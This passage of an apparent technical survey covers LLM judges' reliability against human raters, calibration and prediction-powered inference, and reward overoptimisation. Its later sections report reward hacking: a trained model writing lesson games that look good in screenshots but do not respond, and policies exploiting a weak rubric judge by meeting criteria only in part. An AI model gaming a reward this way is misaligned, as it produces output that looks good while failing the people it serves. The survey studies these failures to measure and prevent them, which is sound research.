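Five pairs of judges were older and newer models from the same provider. All five changes in severity were too large to be chance:

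| Old and new version | Change in mean score | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

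Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the correlation with human ratings rose slightly while the average score fell by 133 points. A developer who kept only questions above a fixed score would discard far more of the same questions after a change like this. The shifts also go in both directions within one model family, so a past update doesn't predict the next one. All the models ran on one hosted platform, and some of the shift may come from changes in how the platform runs them.

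Weighted kappa, which penalises an offset, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not kappa. A developer could therefore watch kappa for signs of a version change, but rescoring a fixed set of essays works better. With 20 essays, a paired test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time; detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Rescoring can also reveal that a model is no longer available. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study, so only eleven judges scored the English essays.

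Another prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges looked best by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This null result is weak evidence that severity is harmless for choosing a judge. All twelve judges' kappas lie between 0.18 and 0.38, and the test could only have detected a reversal at least about half the size of that range.

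### Halo in judges and trained raters

Hu and colleagues had found that GPT models confuse rating criteria, and Sunkavalli tested whether model judges do this more than trained human raters. Sunkavalli measured halo, the correlation that remains between a rater's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality and rater severity. In the pre-registered comparison, halo averaged 0.264 for the model judges and 0.148 for the trained raters, which just met the criterion for concluding that the judges show more halo.

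But the judges' figure came from the Portuguese essays and the human figure from the English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges rate the same traits in the English essays that the people had rated, the result reversed. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one task, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. On neither task did any judge show more halo than the higher of the two human raters.

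These data therefore show no credible sign that judges have more halo than trained people, but they do not establish that judges have less. Sunkavalli added the matched comparison after seeing the first result, and the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Estimates for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they were analysed together with the judges.

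Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each competency instead of one call for all five. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Separate calls for fluency, relevance and answerability are therefore worth their cost, although they don't eliminate halo.

### Human agreement that looks too high

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, from September 2026, had two small judges and nine human annotators score 300 short answers by a small GPT-2 model from 0 to 100. The judges agreed more with each other (0.531) than with people (0.275 for LLaMA-3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B). LLaMA-3 gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, but scored 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5 did so for 92.3% and was only 9.5 points too high.

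The human scores are harder to believe because the annotators agreed so closely. Pairs of annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, and the least similar pair at 0.939. By comparison, the trained raters who scored Sunkavalli's English essays correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports average correlations between human raters of 0.41 to 0.77 for four rating tasks.

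A correlation of 0.967 implies that random error makes up only 3.3% of the variance in one person's scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the error would have a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{0.033} \approx 3.6$ points. People are rarely this precise when they score open-ended answers, and a fifth of these answers were responses to writing tasks.

A wide range of answer quality could explain some of the agreement, since a small GPT-2 model produces many obviously bad answers. By the range formula used earlier for reliability, quality would have to vary about 2.6 times as much as in the most consistent of Calderon and colleagues' four tasks. But if the differences were that obvious, even small judges should have detected more of them. The annotators may also have shared model answers or otherwise influenced each other. The paper describes their ratings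 as independent but does not explain how they were recruited or trained. Without that information, the figure is hard to accept.

How much this affects the conclusion about the judges depends on whether the annotators worked independently. If they did, and each had a reliability of only 0.41, the average of nine would still have a reliability of 0.86, and correcting for this would raise Qwen2.5's correlation only from 0.34 to 0.37. If their scores in effect came from one such person, the corrected correlation would be 0.53. The judges would then agree with people moderately well, and much of their apparent failure would be due to unreliable human scores.

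### Comparing a judge with individual people

Averaging human ratings hides how much people disagree, and three recent methods take this disagreement into account in different ways.

Calderon and colleagues' test checks whether a judge could replace one of the annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and measures, for each item, whether the judge or the omitted person is closer to everyone else. For numerical ratings, the distance between a rating $x$ and the other people's ratings $h_k$ is

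$$d(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j}(x-h_k)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of annotators and $j$ is the omitted one. Suppose three people rate a question 2, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it 3. With the first person left out, the judge is 1 point from the others and that person is 2 points away. With either of the others left out, the distances are 1.00 and 1.41. The judge therefore comes closer than every person on this item, although nobody gave a 3.

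Let $p_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the omitted person, and $p_{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. The judge beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$p_{\text{judge}} > p_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon.$$

A judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a judge, and Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no ties, a judge that is closer than each annotator to the other annotators' ratings on 45% of items can pass if there are enough items, so passing does not mean the judge is as accurate as an expert. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

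Its results can differ sharply from those of a correlation. In a task rating the quality of prompts, GPT-4o mini correlated with the human annotators at only 0.46 but beat 12 of the 13. In a task about images of skin lesions, GPT-4o correlated with the annotators at 0.67 but beat none of the six. The allowance was 0.15 in both cases. Individual annotators were easier to beat in the prompt task because they correlated with each other at only 0.41, compared with 0.77 in the skin lesion task.

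On SummEval's expert ratings, none of six judges passed without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o was at least as close as the omitted expert on 48% of items, with a correlation of 0.54 with the experts. Mistral 7B reached 62%, although its correlation was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of ratings. If most summaries deserve a high mark, a judge that gives nearly everything a high mark will usually be close to the experts without telling good summaries from bad ones. Adding four rated examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's correlation from 0.49 to 0.60, but the average share of experts it beat rose from 0 to 0.77. The examples made it use the scale more like the experts did, a change that correlation barely reflects.

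The original test works best when the same people rate every item, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need the same raters throughout. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. Language models pass in about half of the paper's setups, and whether they pass depends mainly on the task.

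*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with both the average expert score and individual experts. Three experts and 54 judges rated whether each of 1,994 answers matched a reference answer. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average expert score. Han and colleagues then computed the judge's kappa with each expert and compared its average kappa with the experts' agreement with one another, which was 0.801. Of the 36 judges that passed the correlation test, 27 also passed the kappa test. GPT-4o was among the nine that failed the kappa test, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

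The exact line between passing and failing deserves little weight. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. The test measures how many standard deviations a judge is from human agreement, but the standard deviation is estimated from very few pairs of raters, and the comparison group changes with each judge.

Four judges agreed with the experts unusually well, at kappas of 0.804 to 0.813. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people disagree about. Less random error alone could explain the higher agreement, since a judge that makes fewer random errors than a person can agree with an expert more closely than two people agree with each other.

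*Beyond Correlation* divides items by how well people agree on them. In one of its tests, Claude 3 Sonnet decided whether one sentence followed from another, a task for which five people had labelled each pair:

| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
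| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge appears to agree with people as well as they agree with each other, because it exceeds their agreement on disputed items and falls short of it on clear ones. In a simulation, even random labels seemed to match human agreement when enough items were disputed. When two people have already disagreed about an item, a third label cannot agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

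However, part of the gap on clear items comes from how the items were selected. Choosing items on which all five people agree guarantees perfect agreement among those five, but not with a sixth. If all items were equally hard and each person chose the right label with probability $p$, unanimity on 58% of them would imply $p^5 \approx 0.58$, so $p \approx 0.90$. A sixth person would then match the others on about 90% of the unanimous items, close to the judge's 89%. But the unanimous items are probably easier than the rest, so a sixth person should do better than 90%, and some of the gap is likely to be real. Holding back one annotator's labels when selecting the items would measure how much.

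These methods can therefore give different results for the same judge. A strict judge can pass a correlation test but fail a comparison with individual raters, and a mediocre judge can pass that comparison because the raters disagree so much. A clear passage often settles whether a question is answerable, so the items people agree on are the most informative place to look for a judge's mistakes about answerability.

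### How many rated items a comparison needs

The uncertainty of a correlation is easiest to calculate after Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and transforms the limits back. For $r = 0.50$, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 items and from 0.41 to 0.58 with 300. With 50 questions, a developer cannot distinguish a poor reward from a fairly good one.

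The formula assumes roughly normal data, and real intervals can be wider. For Qwen2.5's correlation of 0.340 on 300 answers, it gives an interval of 0.24 to 0.44. The study reports 0.18 to 0.49 from a bootstrap, which recalculates the correlation on many random resamples of the answers. Even that interval may be too narrow, because the 300 answers came from only 100 questions and the bootstrap treated them as unrelated.

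Comparing two judges requires a separate test. Their intervals here overlap, but that doesn't settle whether Qwen2.5 is better than LLaMA-3, because both scored the same answers and an unusual set of answers would affect both correlations. Williams's test accounts for this. If the judges correlate with people at $r_1$ and $r_2$ and with each other at $r_{12}$,

$$t = (r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}},$$

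where $K = 1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$. With 0.340, 0.275, 0.531 and 300 items, $t$ is 1.23, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. If the judges had correlated with each other at 0.95, the same difference would give $t = 3.8$ and be very unlikely to be chance. Small differences between similar judges can therefore be more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

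### Calibration with anchor items

The simplest correction for severity is to have people score a few items, called anchors, and subtract the judge's average error on them from all its scores. Sunkavalli tested this on Portuguese essays that were not among the anchors. The judges' average RMSE fell from 191 to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

Fitting a straight line from judge scores to human scores lowered the error a little further, to 154. Matching the whole distribution of judge scores to the distribution of human scores gave a larger error, 178. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but more anchors would hardly have helped. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so if the calibrated scores have the same spread and correlate with the human scores at 0.52, the expected error is $180\sqrt{2(1-0.52)} \approx 176$.

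Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180, so a calibrated judge, with an error of 154, is only modestly better than no judge, though some of that error comes from noise in the human scores. Calibration removes the offset but cannot make a judge better at telling essays apart.

This matters when scores decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores as the standard, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The errors were much more evenly balanced, but 26% of the decisions were still wrong.

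### Prediction-powered inference

Often a developer doesn't need correct scores for single questions, only a correct average, for example the share of a generator's questions that readers can answer. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from many judge scores and a few human labels. It takes the judge's mean over all items and adds the judge's average error on the labelled ones, with the sign reversed:

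$$\hat\mu = \bar s_{\text{all}} + (\bar h_{\text{labelled}} - \bar s_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Suppose a judge rates 80% of 2,000 questions answerable. People label a random 100 of them and rate 70% answerable, while the judge rated 82% of those 100 answerable. The corrected estimate is $0.80 + (0.70 - 0.82) = 0.68$.

So far this is anchor calibration applied to a mean. The difference lies in the uncertainty, which for $n$ labelled and $N$ scored items is approximately

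$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-s)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{N}.$$

If the judge wrongly accepted 13 of the 100 labelled questions and wrongly rejected one, the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.75. The judge's scores alone would give 0.78 to 0.82, which is narrow but centred on the wrong value. The 100 human labels alone would give 0.61 to 0.79, so adding the judge's scores makes the estimate somewhat more precise without adding the judge's bias.

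A refined version multiplies both judge means by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. Here, a weight of 1 gives 0.68, while a weight of 0 removes the judge's contribution and leaves the human figure of 0.70. A poor judge should get a weight near 0, so it does little harm to the estimate.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends the method to nine common statistical tests and provides them in the Python package evalstats. In simulations with many kinds of judge bias, the corrected tests reported a difference where none existed about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. Tests on uncorrected judge scores made this error far more often.

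For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people was high, at around 0.80 to 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa. The false-positive rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes/no ratings, a higher kappa reduced the risk of false positives, but one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

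This is probably because agreement can rise when a judge becomes less noisy, even if its bias stays the same. A judge that is equally strict towards two generators does not distort the comparison, because the offset cancels. But suppose the judge scores one generator's questions 0.10 too high, perhaps because they are longer. With 200 questions from each generator and a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the difference is 0.10, and the bias usually won't produce a significant difference. If less noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, and the same bias will produce a significant difference about half the time.

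Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six judges scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. The judges' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on 30 essays per topic. The judge scores differed clearly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), but scores from trained raters, who had scored all 860 essays, did not ($p = 0.47$). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. The corrected test gave $p = 0.31$. Across 300 random selections of labelled essays, the corrected tests produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as tests on the human labels alone.

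### When the judge is worth using

If human labels alone are equally safe, the judge has to earn its place by adding precision. Its contribution depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between its scores and the human labels:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}.$$

With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and $\rho^2 = 0.4$, the result is as precise as one from about 47 human labels. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge below 0.2 (about 0.45). Each condition should have at least 30 human labels, and evalstats reports no results below 15. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for averages with fewer than 100 items, because most versions were too narrow.

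Few judges and metrics for question generation meet this standard. The best answerability correlation in *ErrEval*'s comparison on QGEval was 0.460, or a $\rho^2$ of 0.21. With 30 human labels and judge scores for all 3,000 questions, a judge with that correlation would add the equivalent of eight human labels. RQUGE, with a correlation of 0.561 on answer consistency, would add about 14. If people can label another dozen questions in an hour, neither would save much time.

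The correction also depends on how people choose and label the items. The labelled items must be a random sample of those the judge scored, since labels for only the easiest questions would lead the developer to underestimate the judge's errors on the rest. The developer must not use these items to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on other items. After a version change, the developer has to score the labelled items again with the new judge, because the old scores don't show the new judge's errors. If a halo effect or a shared misunderstanding of "answerable" biases the human labels, it will bias the corrected average too.

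Even under ideal conditions, prediction-powered inference corrects averages and comparisons between them, but not individual scores. In the example with 2,000 questions, the developer learns that about 68% are answerable, not 80%, but doesn't learn which of the accepted questions are unanswerable. The developer would need to know this to filter questions or to use the scores as a reward.

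## From correlation to gains under optimisation, 2022 to 2026

A correlation between proxy scores and human ratings describes one fixed set of texts, but optimisation changes that set by making high-scoring texts more common, including those that score highly by mistake. If such mistakes are rare at first, they barely affect the correlation a developer measures before training.

Suppose 99% of a generator's questions are ordinary, with normally distributed proxy scores and human ratings that correlate at 0.60. The other 1% exploit a weakness in the score. Their proxy scores lie three standard deviations above the ordinary average, and their human ratings lie two below it. Over all questions, the correlation is still 0.51. The developer now generates several questions per document and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N selection:

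| Questions generated per document | Chance of keeping an exploit | Average human rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 56% | −0.40 |

Human-rated quality rises at first and then falls below its starting point, while the average proxy score rises the whole way.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced curves of this kind in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised a language model against each of these, both by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and later fell. They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL)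 divergence

$$d = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)},$$

which is zero when the output probabilities $p$ equal the starting probabilities $p_0$ and grows as they move apart. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed

$$\text{gain} \approx \alpha\sqrt{d} - \beta d,$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each reward model. For small $d$ the square root dominates and the gain is steep. The curve peaks at $\sqrt{d} = \alpha/2\beta$.

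A fall in such a curve means that the smaller reward model no longer matches the larger one. The curve does not show where people would disagree with both models in the same way. The constants also come from completed optimisation runs, whereas a developer wants to choose a reward before optimisation begins.

### Ranking accuracy on preference pairs

The usual check before training uses preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. If a prompt has several rejected answers, the preferred one must beat them all:

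$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[r(x_i,y_i^+) > \max_k r(x_i,y_{ik}^-)\right].$$

This measure compares only answers to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts cannot inflate it as they can a pooled correlation. But it does not account for the size of the errors, and the answers usually come from models other than the one the developer will train.

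In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the improvement from training with it. They chose 13 reward models with widely differing scores on RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. They trained four small language models with each reward model and measured the improvement with a separate one. The Spearman correlation between improvement and accuracy on answers to the training prompts stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar for accuracy on RewardBench 2.

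With only 13 reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. One such result would not rule out a strong relationship, but four weak results make one less likely.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are good in general but only one meets a particular user's needs. Human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for meeting those needs, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train that model by reinforcement learning. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark correlated with the quality of the results at 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, compared with at most 0.14 for two older benchmarks.

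Ma and colleagues offer thin evidence for calling their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer training. A random ordering of six models would reach a correlation of 0.37 about one time in four. Swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking could account for the difference between 0.26 and the 0.09 of the older benchmarks. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per domain. This makes the accuracies precise, but the comparison still covers only six reward models.

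An LLM judge rated the final answers. It had agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but when two reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, their choices are likely to differ far less than the two answers in a benchmark pair.

### Harmless and helpful errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally. Shang and colleagues argue that some errors do no harm in training and that a few even help. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the logit of an output $y$ (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

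$$p(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the current probability of the output and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. An output with a reward below the average becomes less likely, so it matters little whether its reward is slightly or far too low, unless it is actually the best output. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect at first, because $p(y)$ is close to zero.

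Shang and colleagues prove that the second kind of harmless error, a wrong reward for improbable outputs, hardly changes the result if those outputs' initial probability is below a certain limit. That limit shrinks exponentially with training time, so rare exploits with high rewards are not safe to ignore in a long training run.

For helpful errors, Shang and colleagues use an example with true rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, and treat the rest as a single bad output. The average true reward is −0.45. Now compare training on the true reward with training on a wrong reward that also gives the mediocre output −1, which makes the average −0.90:

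| Output | Probability | True reward | Change in logit, true reward | Change in logit, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.073 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.313 | −0.025 |
| Bad | 0.70 | −1 | −0.385 | −0.070 |

With the true reward, the mediocre output gains over four times as fast as the best one, because the generator produces it five times as often. Soon the generator produces little else. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best output has a tiny probability and an advantage of only about 0.2, so progress nearly stops. With the wrong reward, only the best output gains. Under these updates, the average true reward takes more than ten times as long to reach 0.9 with the true reward as with the wrong one. Yet the wrong reward's correlation with the true one is only 0.40 over the generator's initial outputs.

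For the same reason, training can stall around a bad output that mistakenly gets a middling proxy reward, even if the best output still has the highest reward. Shang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for satisfying it could lead the model to learn only that constraint. In other cases the model learned both quickly with half marks, so initial difficulty alone does not determine which reward is better.

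Shang and colleagues used the argument to define a modified ranking accuracy that does not penalise a wrong ordering if every rejected answer scores below the language model's current average. It usually predicted the result of training better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with that result also stayed below 0.4. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network, but it explains why no property of the reward alone can predict the result. The same error can help one language model and harm another that starts with different probabilities.

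### Deriving a forecast from human ratings

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) try to forecast, before any optimisation, how much human-rated quality will improve. Their method, PACE, needs a set of texts with proxy scores and several human ratings each. It covers only weak optimisation, in which the output probabilities stay close to their starting values.

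PACE treats optimisation as a reweighting of existing texts. A text with proxy score $r$ gets the new probability

$$p_t \propto p_0\,e^{tr}.$$

At $t = 0$ the distribution is unchanged, and a larger $t$ shifts more probability to high-scoring texts. This distribution has the highest average proxy score of all distributions at the same KL divergence from the starting one, so ideal training with a KL penalty would produce it.

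Let $J$ be the human rating and $\bar J$ its deviation from the mean. Let $Z$ be the proxy score standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $s$ be $t$ times the original standard deviation of the score. The gain in average human rating is then

$$\frac{E[\bar J e^{sZ}]}{E[e^{sZ}]} = E[\bar J Z]\,s + \tfrac12 E[\bar J Z^2]\,s^2 + \dots$$

This follows from expanding $e^{sZ}$ as $1 + sZ + \tfrac12 s^2Z^2 + \dots$. The leading 1 contributes nothing to the numerator because $\bar J$ has mean zero, and the denominator affects only higher powers of $s$.

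The KL divergence has an expansion in $s$ as well, which one can solve for $s$:

$$d = \tfrac12 s^2 + \tfrac13 E[Z^3]\,s^3 + \dots, \qquad s = \sqrt{2d} - \tfrac23 E[Z^3]\,d + \dots$$

Substituting this $s$ into the gain and collecting terms gives

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + Bd, \qquad A = \sqrt2\,E[\bar J Z], \qquad B = E[\bar J Z^2] - \tfrac23 E[\bar J Z]\,E[Z^3].$$

Since $Z$ is standardised, $E[\bar J Z]$ is the Pearson correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings, and $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times that product. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, $A$ is 0.71, and at $d = 0.10$ the gain is about 0.22 to first order. The forecast falls to 0.16 if $B$ is −0.6 and rises to 0.25 if $B$ is 0.3.

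Random rater noise lowers the correlation and widens the spread of the ratings by the same factor, so it cancels out of $A$. This makes the corrections for unreliable ratings unnecessary, although noise still makes the estimate less precise. The spread matters because a reward cannot improve quality much if the texts are all about equally good. For RQUGE on the QGEval questions, the correlation of 0.561 and the estimated spread of 0.62 give a first-order gain in answer consistency of 0.16 points on the 1 to 3 scale at $d = 0.10$. For answerability, the gain is only 0.04.

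$B$ captures what a correlation leaves out. Take two rewards that each give a third of the questions a low score, a third a medium score and a third a high one, at equal distances. One distinguishes bad questions from the rest, much like the scores in Hosking and Riedel's plots. The other distinguishes the best questions from the rest:

| Human ratings at low, medium and high scores | Correlation | $A$ | $B$ | Forecast gain at $d = 0.10$ | Exact gain at $d = 0.10$ | Largest possible gain |
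|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.58 | −0.17 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.87 | 0.58 | +0.17 | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.67 |

The correlations are identical, but the gains already differ at weak optimisation and differ by a factor of two at the limit.

The formula has the same shape as the best-of-N curve from 2022, but $A$ and $B$ come from ratings collected in advance. It does not show where the gain will later peak, because a negative $B$ means only that the gain starts to level off, and the terms that PACE leaves out become important as $d$ grows.

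### Tests of the forecast

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on SummEval's summaries, on machine translations and on short stories. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy score and the average of the other raters as the human reference. They estimated $A$ and $B$ on 30% of the items, then reweighted the remaining 70% and compared the actual gain with the forecast. These are the average errors at $d = 0.10$, in the units of each rating scale:

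| | Summaries, human proxy | Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average actual gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |
| Error with $A$ and $B$ | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Error with $A$ only | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Error using reliability instead of correlation | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |

The full forecast's errors were 4% to 17% of the gain. A forecast from reliability alone did far worse on summaries and translations. With GPT-4o as the proxy, its error was more than twice that of predicting no gain.

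Most of the accuracy comes from $A$. Across a range of optimisation strengths, adding $B$ lowered the average error in all four settings, though for stories the improvement could be due to chance. It helped in only 56% to 67% of the individual splits. In a quarter to a half of the splits, the interval for $B$ included zero, and when this happens Choi and colleagues advise reporting the forecast both with and without $B$. Isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve to the ratings, did about equally well.

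The method also worked when actual reward models scored the summaries. With a Skywork model, adding $B$ reduced the error by 27%. With three other fixed reward models, it reduced the error on all four rating dimensions.

None of these tests trained a model or produced new text. In the only experiment that did involve training, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 968 preference pairs chosen by the Skywork reward model. They then used the trained model's probabilities to reweight 32 existing answers per prompt, and scored the result with a second reward model instead of people. The average gain was 0.021, while ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence would have gained 0.042. The forecast works out at about 0.038. Training therefore achieved about half the ideal gain, even though it had changed the model only slightly.

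Adding $B$ moved the forecast closer to the result of training but further from the ideal gain. Its apparent benefit in this experiment is partly luck, because $B$ happened to be negative and so offset a shortfall that $B$ does not describe.

The permitted range is also narrow. Choi and colleagues checked the forecast mainly up to $d = 0.10$, but best-of-N selection with continuous scores has a KL divergence of

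$$d = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is 0.19 for the best of two, 1.40 for the best of ten and 3.62 for the best of 100. Even choosing the best of two is usually outside the tested range.

Rare exploits are another problem. In the example with 1% exploits, $B$ is about −0.23, which lowers the forecast at $d = 0.10$ only from 0.23 to 0.21, so the forecast barely indicates the collapse at the best of 100. A sample of 100 rated questions would contain no exploits 37% of the time. When Choi and colleagues gave 1% of the stories extremely high proxy scores, their estimates of $B$ no longer resembled the originals.

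The main tests also reweight all items together, so part of the gain can come from favouring documents that happen to have better texts. Forecasting the gain from training would require the correlation and spread within documents.

### A reward for teaching pages

*CogEvol* (2026) describes language models that write slides and interactive web pages for lessons, and reports one of the more complete checks of a reward in use. An early reward scored the pages mostly from screenshots. When the developers trained a small model on data that included many games, its game score fell by 12.1 points, although other kinds of page improved. The model had learned to write games that looked good in their opening frame but did not respond to the player.

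The developers then added a program that opens each page in a browser and operates its controls, and they gave a reward of zero to pages that failed. They retrained from the same checkpoint on the same data, and the game score rose by 5.8 points. A larger model trained on the old reward had looked only mediocre at games, dropping 9.7 points by the old score, but it dropped 36 points by the new one.

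*CogEvol* compared its new reward with human ratings of 128 pages, scored from 0 to 5 for overall quality. The rank correlation was 0.749. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. A constant offset cancels in GRPO, but it would make 0.54 misleading as a measure of quality.

The correlation deserves more caution than the offset. The report refers to "the rater", so the human reference may be one person's opinion, and no inter-rater reliability is available. The 128 pages came from only eight prompts and two models, a weak small one and a strong large one, so the pooled correlation may be higher than the correlation among the eight pages that one model writes for one prompt. The team could calculate the correlation within those groups from the same ratings.

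Part of the disagreement was deliberate. The rater gave some credit, presumably for appearance, to 13 of the 18 pages that got a reward of zero for not responding. The team kept the zeros because partial credit would have encouraged the model to write more such pages. A reward that agrees less well with human ratings can therefore be safer to optimise.

The developers also tried complete courses by hand before and after the change. The share of unusable pages fell from 6 of 24 to 3 of 30, and all eight games in the later round were playable. The prompts differed somewhat between the rounds and the numbers are small, so the fall could be due to chance, but people did at least check the optimised model's output.

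### Rubric rewards and their reference judges

In rubric-based training, an LLM judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it judges to be met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and compared both with a panel of three stronger models.

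Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical errors were accepting answers that met only part of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

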